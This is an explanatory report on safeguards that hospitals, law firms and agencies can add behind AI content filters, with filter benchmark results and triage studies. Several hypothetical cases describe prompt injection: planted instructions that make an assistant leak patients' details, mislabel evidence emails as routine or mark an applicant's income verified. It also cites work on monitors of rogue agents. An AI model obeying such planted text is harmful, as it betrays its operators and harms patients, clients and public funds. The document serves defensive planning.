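# Compensating controls for threats that AI content filters miss in medicine, law and government

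## What a filter misses and what a compensating control is

An AI content filter is a classifier that labels each input and output of an AI system as a threat or as harmless, then blocks or flags the threats. Hospitals, law firms and public agencies often depend on such filters because they buy the underlying language model from another company and cannot easily change how it behaves. A threat can be a harmful request, a sign that a person is in danger, a harmful answer from the model, or planted instructions. Planted instructions, which security specialists call "prompt injection", are text in a document or message written to make the AI system that reads it act against its operator's wishes.

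Content filters miss some threats, and many threats in professional settings are hard to spot. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that filters stop obvious problems but let through those that depend on context, such as medical guidance that sounds plausible and is wrong. All three work for a company that sells AI governance products, and they offer no measurements. They also describe filters largely as word lists, although many current filters are themselves language models. Their practical advice, which is to ask what the filter does not cover and to request documentation of the controls beyond it, is more convincing. Security specialists have long called this kind of safeguard a compensating control. In AI, it is a safeguard outside the filter that gives comparable protection where the filter falls short.

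### One message through the system

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's AI assistant reads 10,000 patient messages a day and drafts replies. Twenty of those messages carry a threat: 15 show a patient in danger, and 5 contain planted instructions.

One of the 15 comes from a woman who wants to move Thursday's appointment and mentions, in her last line, that her chest has felt tight since breakfast. The input filter first gives her message a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is to be a threat. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, say 0.50, the filter blocks or flags the message. Otherwise the message goes to the model as harmless. Hers is mostly about scheduling and scores 0.20, so the model receives it and drafts a courteous reply offering the following Tuesday. An output filter, a second classifier with its own threshold, then scores the draft and passes it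 because it is a harmless sentence about appointments.

That is a miss, or false negative, because the filter labelled a threat harmless. An output filter that receives only the draft is unlikely to correct the miss, because the danger was in the woman's message.

How a filter should respond to a threat it detects depends on the kind of threat. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk medical questions, each input filter blocked the queries it judged unsafe and returned a standard refusal. A refusal suits a request for something harmful. But a woman who reports a tight chest and gets a standard refusal is hardly better off than if the filter had missed her message, so the filter has to alert a person when a message shows signs that the user may be in danger.

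Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, ran a complete pipeline on 970 test prompts, 720 of which were labeled "harmful". At a threshold of 0.50, the input filter blocked 698 of the harmful prompts and missed 22. The model refused 5 of those 22 and answered the other 17. So a model may still refuse a harmful prompt that the filter misses, but the hospital cannot count on that for the woman's message, which contains no request that a model would refuse.

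### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

Recall is the share of threats that the filter catches, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the filter labels as threats. Neither recall nor the false alarm rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is a threat. At the hospital, the base rate is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 percent.

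Because the scores of threats and harmless items overlap, a lower threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless items, so recall and the false alarm rate rise together. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a small filter built on GPT-2, an early language model, had a recall of 85 percent at a threshold of 0.37 and 100 percent at 0.15. Precision, the share of alerts that were real, fell from 77 to 55 percent. The published figures imply that the test set had equal numbers of threats and harmless items, which would mean the false alarm rate rose from 25 to about 83 percent. A better filter raises fewer false alarms at the same recall, but lowering its threshold still increases both.

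Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a more elaborate setup. It sent prompts that scored below 0.30 straight to the model, blocked those that scored 0.90 or above, and used a second check on the model's answers to the rest.

| Setting | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Single threshold at 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Two thresholds with a check on answers | 5.6% | 4.0% |

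Neither of the two filtered settings is better on both measures. The check on answers stopped 13 replies, 6 of them to harmless prompts. In the table, "answered" means only that the model did not refuse; nobody verified that every answer was harmful. The harmless prompts came from a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer needless refusals.

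A filter's average recall can also hide a blind spot, which is a kind of threat on which recall is much lower than average. The harmful prompts in this experiment came from two collections, and at the 0.50 threshold the input filter missed 0.6 percent of one and 9.5 percent of the other. The hospital therefore needs separate recall figures for patients in danger and for planted instructions.

It might seem that a hospital should simply set the threshold very low, since a missed emergency costs far more than a needless flag. The base rate is what makes this expensive. The share of alerts that are real follows from all three quantities:

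share of alerts that are real = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

*StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors that watch AI agents for rogue behaviour, does this calculation at a base rate of 8.1 percent. A monitor with a recall of 95.4 percent and a false alarm rate of 5.6 percent is right in about 60 percent of its alerts. A pattern-matching monitor had a recall of 86 percent, but its false alarm rate was 78 percent, so only 8.9 percent of its alerts were right, barely better than picking cases at random. Threats at the hospital are about forty times rarer than in that test, and each percentage point of false alarm rate there sends staff about 100 harmless messages a day, five times the number of threats. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a filter adapted to Taiwan's language and culture, reports from its own deployments that false alarms degrade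 the user's experience and raise maintenance costs.

Some filters barely allow their threshold to be adjusted. A filter built on a language model gives its verdict as a word, and engineers turn that into a score by taking the probability the model assigned to the first token (word or piece of a word) of its answer. This method can fail for filters that write out their reasoning before the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one whose scores were zero or one in 99.8 percent of cases. Holding its false alarm rate to 1 percent left it with only about a tenth of its recall. A deployer (the hospital, firm or agency using the system) should ask to see the spread of scores before planning around a threshold it may not be able to move.

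### Where the idea of a compensating control comes from

If no workable threshold stops the filter from missing threats, other safeguards must protect against them. Three American bodies have written criteria for when one safeguard may replace another.

The payment-card industry has the strictest rules. Companies that handle card data must meet the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. If a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents a company from meeting a requirement as written, the company may use a compensating control instead. The control must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, go beyond what the standard already demands, and address any additional risk created by not meeting the requirement.

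The Council gives the example of administrators' passwords, which the standard requires companies to encrypt in transit. A company that sends them unencrypted cannot offer its complex passwords and lockout rules as compensation, because those measures don't stop someone from intercepting a readable password and the standard already requires them. Strong passwords on the hospital's staff accounts would likewise do nothing about the woman's message.

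Not every excuse for the gap counts as a constraint. *All About INFI*, a set of slides by O'Connor and Bloomfield for the PCI Security Standards Council, rules out poor planning and customer convenience. By that standard, a hospital could cite the overlap between the scores of threats and harmless messages as a technical constraint, but not its own decision to raise the threshold merely to quiet complaints. The Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* also clarifies that a compensating control cannot make up for a requirement that a company missed in the past. Likewise, a new safeguard at the hospital does not catch messages the filter has already missed, so the hospital has to search stored logs to find them.

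The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security standards for US federal agencies, accepts more reasons for using a substitute. Its *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* allows one where the standard control is technically infeasible, too costly, or damaging to the organisation's mission. For instance, a small organisation with too few people to separate sensitive duties can use more frequent audits or stronger personnel screening instead. One missing control may need several substitutes. The organisation must explain in writing why it could not use the original control and how the substitute meets the need, then assess and accept the risk. An older definition, still in NIST's glossary entry for *compensating security control*, covers management and operational measures as well as technical ones, so a rule about who reads which messages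 can qualify just as software can.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted NIST's wording for medical devices. In the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), a compensating control is outside the device's design, and the user puts it in place and configures it in the field. In one of the guidance's examples, a networked device has a weakness that would let an intruder interfere with it. The manufacturer finds that the device works safely without the hospital network, and instructs users to configure the network to block unauthorised access to the device.

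| | When a substitute may stand in | Protection it must give | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI Security Standards Council | A documented technical or business constraint | A similar level of defence, beyond existing requirements | A worksheet for each control, with yearly review by an assessor |
| NIST | The standard control is infeasible, too costly or harmful to the mission | Equivalent or comparable | A rationale and a decision to accept the risk |
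| FDA | The manufacturer's design lacks the control | Supplementary or comparable | The manufacturer's process for assessing risk |

The definitions differ in wording but share a test. The substitute must address the same risk as the control it replaces, give comparable protection, and be documented in writing. The FDA is the least specific about the written record, asking manufacturers to document how they assess risk, while the PCI Council wants an entry for every control.

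None of the three definitions mentions AI filters, and none fits them exactly. The PCI and NIST rules concern a control that is absent, whereas a filter that misses some threats is present and partly working. The FDA's definition is the closest because it allows for supplementary protection and assumes a user who cannot redesign the product, such as a hospital using another company's filter. However, the FDA guidance does not count the loss of confidential information as patient harm, and attackers may plant instructions to cause that loss. A hospital that borrows the definition should add such losses to it.

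The PCI worksheet is easy to adapt to AI content filters. It has entries for the constraint, the compensating control, the objective, the added risk, the tests that validated the control, and the process that keeps it working. For the woman's message, the constraint is that the hospital cannot retrain the filter, and the objective is that someone reaches a patient in danger in time. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* adds a rule worth copying, that an assessor who helped design or implement a control may not assess it.

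### Preventing, detecting and limiting harm

Compensating controls work at different stages of an attack, and a good substitute often combines several. PCI DSS describes a company whose network interface has a flaw that the vendor has not yet patched. The company can restrict the interface to the devices that need it, which prevents most attacks from starting. It can monitor all traffic to the interface to detect an attack in progress. It can also divide its internal network into segments to limit how far an intruder gets. The FDA recommends a NIST framework with a similar division, in which organisations first identify what is at risk, then protect, detect, respond and recover.

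For AI systems, the main candidates for compensating controls are limits on access, logs that are searched later, and human review. What a control can achieve depends on when it is applied. A nurse who reads each draft before it goes out can prevent harm, while one who reads a sample the next morning can only detect it.

The hospital needs a different mix of controls for each of its two kinds of threat. Planted instructions do harm through the actions the assistant can take, so preventing it from sending records outside the hospital limits the damage even if the filter misses all 5 messages. That restriction doesn't protect the 15 patients in danger, because their harm comes from delay. A log search that finds the woman's message on Friday may find it too late. Since a substitute control must address the same risk as the original, the hospital has to justify its controls separately for each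 kind of threat.

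## What a missed threat does in medicine, law and government

How much protection a deployer needs behind its filter depends on what happens after the filter misses a threat and whether anyone can step in before the harm is complete. Filters miss threats in medicine, law and government for much the same reasons, but the consequences and the chances to intervene differ.

### Why filters built for general chat miss more here

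A filter for a public chatbot mostly looks for content that stands out from ordinary conversation, such as abuse or a request for help with a weapon. In professional work, dangerous and legitimate requests use the same words. A pharmacist checking a prescription and a person planning an overdose may both ask when a drug becomes toxic. A defence lawyer has to ask how a fraud worked, and a benefits investigator has to ask how people forge payslips. A filter that flags every such question stops routine work, so whoever controls the threshold is likely to raise it and let some dangerous requests through.

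Professional framing also makes threats harder to detect. Anyone can write a message with a job title, a case number and the right abbreviations, and these make the sender seem entitled to an answer. A hospital's login records show who is a nurse, but a filter that receives only the text has no access to them.

The harm often comes from a wrong dose, a wrong deadline or an improper disclosure. A reply that gives ten times the right dose, or the wrong last day for an appeal, can be polite and fluent. Spotting the mistake requires the patient's chart or the court's calendar, and a general filter has neither. Burt and colleagues suggest that filters stay shallow because they run every time anyone uses the system, so they generally rely on fast, inexpensive methods. Their examples of harm without banned words include passing one user's confidential information to another and treating a protected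 group worse than others.

Finally, these systems read documents that outsiders wrote, whereas in public chat most of the text comes from the user. A hospital's assistant reads referral letters, a law firm's reads whatever the other side hands over, and an agency's reads the evidence that applicants upload. Some of those outsiders have a reason to influence the result, and an instruction they plant may sit among thousands of ordinary sentences. It need not look strange, because office documents are also full of genuine instructions to the reader, such as a note to disregard an earlier draft.

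These reasons follow from how filters work, and how much each contributes will vary by system. The clearest measurement of the problem comes from medicine.

### Medicine: a patient in danger and no alert

The woman with the tight chest receives a polite reply offering her an appointment the following Tuesday. Nothing in it suggests that her last line mattered, so she may reasonably conclude that it didn't. The delay does no harm if she has strained a muscle, but if she is having a heart attack, every hour she waits can destroy heart muscle that no later treatment will restore. The reply may even be worse than silence, because a patient who hears nothing might phone instead.

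The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors* mentions a lawsuit by a 55-year-old American pastor, who alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly misdiagnosed the symptoms of a blood clot in his lungs that nearly killed him. One case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Their *Nature Medicine* study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, examined how urgently it told patients to seek care. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included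 a misleading comment, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, or 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

In half of the descriptions only one level was correct. Among these, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6 percent), telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses covered only two illnesses. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In the asthma case, the answers identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning and then explained it away. The assistant made no such error in a separate set of 128 responses on stroke,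 anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies and failed on those where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. The woman's one vague line is nothing like a textbook heart attack, so the risk of a similar error may be higher in her case.

Misleading comments from friends and family had a smaller effect. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable, they raised the share of responses with a changed level from 3.3 to 13.3 percent, and nearly all of those responses stayed within the acceptable range. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

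These were errors of judgement by the assistant. The study also tested something closer to a filter, a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline and should appear when a user describes suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of such patients, and for the other 10 it appeared in none of the 160 responses. Six of the 14 described a patient who had thought of a method, which the researchers treat as more serious, yet the banner appeared for only one of those six.

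In one comparison especially relevant to hospitals, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to a 27-year-old patient's account of suicidal thoughts, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same account. Normal laboratory results do not make a suicidal patient safer. They may have made the message look more like routine medical correspondence, but this is a guess, because the researchers recorded only whether the banner appeared.

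OpenAI disputes the study. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gives a misleading picture of real-world performance. The researchers required the assistant to choose one of four letters, which real patients do not ask it to do.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether such requirements matter, using models from OpenAI and other companies. On their own asthma case, three of five models chose the emergency letter in between 0 and 24 percent of attempts, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer freely. On the original study's four emergency descriptions, however, six models recommended too little urgency more often with free text (50 percent of responses)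 than with the original prompt (17 percent). All the free-text errors were advice to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow. In 60 percent of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was asked to check or report.

OpenAI's objection to the 51.6 percent figure is therefore reasonable, since the figure depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question and should not be applied to other systems. The objection is weaker for the finding about the banner. Both versions of the suicidal patient's message asked for an answer in the same format, so the format cannot explain why the banner vanished when the message included laboratory results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and their results do not change that finding.

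The two sides also disagree about whether the test was easier or harder than real life. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that it was easier, because clinicians wrote clear descriptions, whereas real patients leave things out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients can answer follow-up questions, which the original prompt didn't allow. Both arguments are reasonable for a chatbot, but the hospital's assistant drafts one reply to one message, so it has less chance to make up for a poor description.

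OpenAI has since replaced the version in the study. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as better at recognising when a user may need urgent care. Physicians who reviewed the model's answers found fewer missed warning signs than in answers from older models or other physicians. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) then announced the feature's wider release to adults in the United States. Both announcements rely on the company's own evaluations, and neither gives results for the crisis banner.

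A chatbot's stated confidence gives a hospital almost no help in finding the answers that need checking. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 psychiatric emergencies and stated high confidence every time. They stated high confidence in 95.6 percent of all their ratings. A chatbot that recognises danger may also fail to respond fully. *Large language models for late-life depression* compared three chatbots. ChatGPT did best and recognised all the warning signs in 48 of 60 cases, but it gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30.

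The hospital's 5 daily messages with planted instructions do harm differently. Suppose one contains an instruction to include other patients' appointment details in the reply. If the filter misses it and the assistant follows it, the details leave the hospital within seconds, and those patients have no way of knowing. KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI's Lack of Guardrails?* (2026) notes that AI systems are already used in billing and scheduling, and increasingly in decisions about patients. Planted instructions can do more harm when an assistant can change a bill or a waiting list.

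### Law: planted text and lost secrets

In a hypothetical lawsuit, a law firm uses an AI assistant to summarise the documents that the other side hands over. One document contains a planted instruction for any AI system to describe a group of emails as routine. The filter labels the document harmless, and the summary describes the emails as routine. The lawyer relies on the summary to decide what to read, so she never opens them. Her client later settles for less than the emails would have justified.

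Nothing looks wrong after the miss. The lawyer's advice to her client makes sense given the summary she has read. Unlike a fabricated citation, which someone can look up, an omission leaves no clue. Weeks may pass before the settlement, and anyone could correct the summary in that time by reading the emails, but nobody has a reason to. Once the client has signed, reopening the agreement will usually be difficult.

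A lawyer who planted such text would risk her career, which probably keeps this rare. But the text could come from her client, or from an employee who wrote the document long before the lawsuit began, and professional discipline would not deter either of them.

The second kind of miss is a harmful answer. The firm asks its assistant to draft a reply to a settlement offer and lets it search the client's file, which includes a note that the client would accept $200,000. The draft rejects the $150,000 offer and says that it falls short of the $200,000 the client needs. That sentence is harmful only because the opposing side will read it, so an output filter classifies it as ordinary business writing.

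If the letter goes out, the firm loses much of its bargaining power. A court might order the other side to return the letter, but it cannot make the opposing lawyers forget the figure. They are also the first people to notice the mistake, and they have little reason to mention it. The only good time to intervene is before the firm sends the letter, when a lawyer who knows the file should recognise the figure at once. This kind of disclosure loses the client money in a commercial dispute, and in a criminal defence or an asylum claim it could endanger someone's freedom or safety.

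### Government: one error, many people

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI assistant to draft decisions on claims. A claimant sells her car, and the assistant wrongly counts the one-off payment as monthly income. She receives a polite refusal that cites a real rule. The output filter passes the letter because the error can't be detected without her file. She falls behind on rent, and if she wins her money back six months later, she may already have lost her home.

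The same assistant reads every file, so it is likely to repeat the error wherever the same facts appear, whereas an official who misreads the rule harms only the people in her own caseload. If the agency decides 3,000 claims a month and 2 percent involve a one-off payment, the assistant could wrongly refuse 60 people a month. A filter that scores one letter at a time cannot detect the repetition. It can miss bias for the same reason. Burt and colleagues point out that an AI system's decision may be biased in effect without any intent. Each refusal might look defensible, and the unfairness might be visible only when someone compares refusal rates between groups.

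A manipulated decision is different because someone gains from it. An applicant could upload a letter with planted instructions to mark his income as verified. The agency would then pay money it does not owe, and nobody would have a personal reason to complain. If the instructions instead redirect someone else's payment to a new bank account, the victim will probably notice the day the money fails to arrive, and the agency can pay her again.

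An assistant can also do damage without stating anything false. An analysis of chatbot liability on the legal website Mondaq describes a customer who writes that he disputes a transaction. The chatbot answers "politely, accurately, and uselessly" and never passes the message to the department that handles disputes. The consequences depend on the rules for giving notice. Under US Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a qualifying notice to a bank can be oral or written, and it starts the bank's procedure for resolving errors. Under Regulation Z, formal notice of a credit billing error generally must be in writing and reach the creditor's designated address within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. A chatbot that tells a customer his dispute is open could leave him waiting while his formal right expires.

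Benefits appeals carry the same danger. A claimant tells the agency's assistant that the agency's decision is wrong, receives a clear explanation of the rules, and assumes she has appealed. By the time she learns that no appeal was filed, the deadline has passed.

A benefits claimant has good reason to trust an answer from a public agency's chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, discussed on Mondaq, an airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, although the airline's policy required him to ask beforehand. A Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline argued that the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal was not persuaded that the customer should have trusted that page over the chatbot. This was a small-claims decision about a private company and does not bind American courts.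 Even so, its reasoning about trust applies at least as well to a public agency, because a benefits claimant, unlike an airline customer, cannot go to a competitor.

### What too much blocking costs

Responding to missed threats by blocking more requests or making the assistant more cautious shifts some of the harm onto people whose requests are legitimate. In the ChatGPT Health study, the assistant recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home. Most of those 83 responses recommended an appointment, and none recommended going to an emergency department. One needless appointment does little harm, but many together take up time that sicker patients need. In a Sacred Heart University survey cited in TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026), 38 percent of respondents already faced long waits for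 appointments and 24 percent found it hard to book one.

Refusals do more damage, and they affect people whose lives involve the subjects that filters look for. A patient may need to ask about an overdose. A claimant who needs rehousing because her partner beats her may have her application blocked for describing violence, just when she most needs help. If a defence lawyer's AI assistant refuses to read evidence of an assault, she may paste it into a consumer chatbot instead, where her client's confidential information has less protection. These harms are easy to overlook because people who are refused often just leave.

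TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* retells an anonymous Reddit post about a man who dropped his chopsticks at dinner, felt numb in one hand and began to sound strange. His family asked ChatGPT, which urged them to get emergency help, and the hospital confirmed a stroke. If the account is accurate, a filter that refused all questions about emergencies would have denied the family that advice. The article also warns that an assistant that treats every symptom as an emergency would soon be useless.

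Thomas Schenk, chief medical officer of a company that manages specialist care, told Healthcare Brew that the models should err on the side of caution, while Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the ChatGPT Health study, stressed that people need these tools because access to healthcare is limited, and called for testing to show where safeguards should go. These views are easier to reconcile when the filter can do something less drastic than refuse. According to TechTarget, Amazon One Medical's assistant automatically connects patients to clinical care if they show urgent symptoms. At the hospital, a needless alert about the woman's chest would take a nurse a few minutes and the woman would still get her appointment, though those minutes would add up with 10,000 messages a day.

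Giving the system more context does not safely resolve this trade-off. Adding findings such as test results cut needless escalation in Ramaswamy and colleagues' non-urgent cases from 95.3 to 34.4 percent. But normal test results removed the crisis banner from the system's responses in the suicidal patient's case. A deployer that adds patient records to reduce false alarms should check whether its filter now misses more patients in danger.

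### Which misses to deal with first

A single missed threat is most severe in medicine, because it can kill a patient. In government, a wrong benefits decision usually does less harm to each person, but it can affect hundreds before anyone corrects it. In law, the harm depends on the case. A death can't be reversed, nor can the disclosure of a secret to an opponent. Lost money is the easiest harm to reverse, though a late repayment may not undo an eviction.

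The time to intervene ranges from seconds for a leaked record to months for a faulty benefits rule, but extra time helps only if someone notices the problem. The law firm has weeks to discover that its summary is wrong and may never do so, while the claimant whose payment disappears will report it herself. Wrong refusals fall between these two cases, because each claimant sees her own letter, but many will assume that the agency is right, and none can see the other 59.

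These differences suggest three levels of priority. A miss is urgent if the harm is irreversible and occurs within hours or as soon as a message is sent, so the control has to work before then. It is high priority if there is more time but the problem could easily go unnoticed until it is too late, so someone has to look for it. It is medium priority if the affected person will notice quickly and the deployer can remedy the harm. Within each level, more severe harms come first. The ranking is a judgement, and a deployer should change it where its cases differ. A criminal defence firm, for instance, might put a distorted summary of the evidence at the top of the high-priority group.

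| Kind of miss | Severity | Can it be undone? | Time to intervene | Who would notice | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient in danger gets a routine reply | Death or lasting injury | No | Minutes to hours | The patient or family, perhaps too late | Urgent |
| A letter reveals a client's secret to the other side | A weaker case; in some cases, loss of freedom | No | Until the letter goes out | The opponent, who may keep quiet | Urgent |
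| Planted instructions send patient records outside the hospital | Loss of privacy, possibly for many people | No | Seconds | Probably nobody | Urgent |
| An agency repeats a wrong benefits decision | Lost income, and perhaps a home, for many people | Partly, through back payments | Weeks to months | Each claimant sees one case, but not the pattern | High |
| An appeal never reaches the right department | Loss of the right to challenge a decision | Often not after the deadline | Until the deadline | The claimant, probably afterwards | High |
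| Planted text distorts a summary of evidence | A lost case or a poor settlement | Usually only before the case ends | Often weeks | Probably nobody | High |
| Planted text wins an applicant money he is not owed | Loss of public money | Partly, if the agency can recover it | Until payment, or later by recovery | Probably nobody | High |
| Planted instructions divert someone's benefit payment | A missed payment for one person | Yes, by paying again | Until payday, or soon after | The person who is not paid | Medium |

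## Measuring what the filter misses

Published recall figures give a deployer only a rough idea of how many threats of each kind its filter will miss, because the same filter can have 98.6 percent recall in one study and 46.8 percent in another. A hospital, law firm or agency has to measure its filter on its own traffic, and then find a way to count the threats that nobody noticed.

### Two filters on two test sets

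MedHarm, the medical benchmark from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, contains 1,100 harmful queries in ten categories, including deliberate overdose and dangerous drug interactions. Language models drafted the queries, and experts with a medical background rewrote or removed the poor ones. About 40 percent of the queries use professional or forensic framing. To measure false alarms, the researchers also ran 1,000 harmless questions from the US medical licensing exam through each filter.

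OpenAI's moderation filter blocked 506 of the 1,100 harmful queries (a recall of 46.0 percent) and 2 of the exam questions (a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent). Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small filter from Meta, blocked 1,085 of the harmful queries (98.6 percent) and 74 of the exam questions (7.4 percent). The recall figures for two other filters, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, are unreliable because the printed percentages don't match the printed counts. For ShieldGemma, the table gives a recall of 98.5 percent, but its count of 1,044 is 94.9 percent of the queries.

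Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested the same two filters and 17 others in eight fields, including law. They collected rules from bar associations and courts and used language models to write cases that break each rule, for instance by forging a document or fabricating evidence. They then made a harmless version of each case, keeping most of the wording. The OpenAI filter flagged 4.8 percent of the harmful legal cases, and Llama Guard flagged 46.8 percent. Llama Guard's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, implies that it also flagged about 48 percent of the harmless versions, so it was no better than chance at telling the two apart.

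The two studies used different threats and different harmless cases. A filter that looks for violence and self-harm may recognise a question about poisoning but have no category for a forged court filing. Exam questions are also easy to tell apart from requests for a lethal dose, whereas Kang and colleagues' harmless cases closely resemble the harmful ones. Recall and the false alarm rate therefore depend on both the filter and the test set, so a buyer needs a description of the test to interpret either number.

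Recall can also mislead when it is reported without the false alarm rate. Llama Guard 2, an older version, had the highest recall on law, at 86.6 percent, but its scores imply that it also flagged roughly nine in ten harmless cases. Granite Guardian 3B had a recall of 74.3 percent and an implied false alarm rate of about 11 percent, which makes it far more useful to a law firm.

Test results can also depend on whether the filter sees single requests or conversations. On cases that Kang and colleagues built from a US Treasury report on AI in finance, Granite Guardian 3B caught 87.9 percent of threats in single requests and 8.9 percent in conversations. In programming and cybersecurity, most filters did better on conversations, so no general rule converts one result into the other. The hospital's assistant reads single messages, some with attachments, and its test cases should take the same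 form.

### Why scores drop on unfamiliar data

Developers usually train a filter on one part of a collection of examples and test it on the rest. The test examples are new to the filter, but they come from the same sources as the training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the results. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, gathered 18 datasets with 105,000 examples of attacks and harmless text, and trained simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One set of tests used the ordinary split. Another left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the classifier on that dataset alone.

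The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 under the ordinary split and 0.912 on an unfamiliar dataset. Across four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

An eight-point drop can mean many more false alarms, as one of the datasets shows. It consists of harmless office emails from the energy company Enron. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of them when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4 percent when it had never seen any. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, but that difference can hardly explain such a large gap. At the hospital, the same change would raise false alarms from 80 a day to more than 1,700.

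The gap may exist partly because the classifiers learn to recognise where a text comes from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the source dataset, and it was right 96.6 percent of the time. A filter can therefore score well by treating anything that looks like an office email as harmless, but this stops working when the emails look different. Removing the most obvious shortcuts barely changed the results, so Fomin does not claim to have proved this cause. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

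Fomin built these classifiers for the study, so the size of the drop may differ for commercial filters. Still, a deployer can ask the vendor whether any of the published results come from a source that the filter never saw in training, since they often do not. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) present a filter in *PromptShield* that caught 65.3 percent of planted instructions at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, while PromptGuard, a well-known filter from Meta, caught 9.4 percent. But they trained their filter on one part of their own benchmark and tested it on another, which gave it an advantage over PromptGuard.

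Fomin also ran commercial filters on the collection, and the results apply to both of the hospital's kinds of threat. A version of Llama Guard caught 97.4 percent of harmful requests but only 27.4 percent of planted instructions. PromptGuard 2, which is meant to catch planted instructions, caught 37.3 percent of them. Some deployers instead use a general language model as the filter and describe in a prompt what it should look for. Fomin tried four wordings of such a prompt, which caught between 11 and 93 percent of planted instructions. The wording that caught 93 percent also flagged 91 percent of the harmless emails in one dataset. Because a change in wording can alter the results this much, anyone who edits the prompt should measure the filter again.

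### One day at the hospital

The MedHarm figures give the hospital a first estimate for its 20 threats and 9,980 harmless messages a day.

| | OpenAI's filter | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.0% | 98.6% |
| False alarm rate | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| Threats caught per day | 9.2 | 19.7 |
| Threats missed per day | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| False alarms per day | 20 | 739 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 32% | 2.6% |

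OpenAI's filter misses more than half of the threats, probably including the case of the woman with the tight chest. Llama Guard misses almost none, but staff must find about 20 real threats among some 760 alerts every day. Whether the hospital can handle that depends on its staffing.

The MedHarm figures may not apply to the hospital, so neither column is a forecast. MedHarm contains requests for harmful information, whereas the hospital is looking for patients in danger and planted instructions. A suicidal patient who asks about a lethal dose is in danger and requesting harmful information, but the woman asks only to move an appointment. If Llama Guard caught planted instructions at the rate in Fomin's study, it would miss an average of 3.6 of the 5 that arrive each day, instead of one every two weeks.

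The false alarm figures are just as uncertain. Unlike exam questions, real messages from patients ramble, contain spelling mistakes and describe symptoms in the first person. OpenAI's rate is also based on only two blocked questions out of 1,000. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate on exam questions is 0.02 to 0.72 percent, or 2 to 72 false alarms a day at the hospital.

### Writing a local test

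A local test starts with people who know the work. At the hospital, nurses who sort patient messages can describe the emergencies that patients mention in passing, and security staff can write harmless imitations of planted instructions. At a benefits agency, caseworkers know which letters are really appeals. The best test cases to start with are real incidents with identifying details removed.

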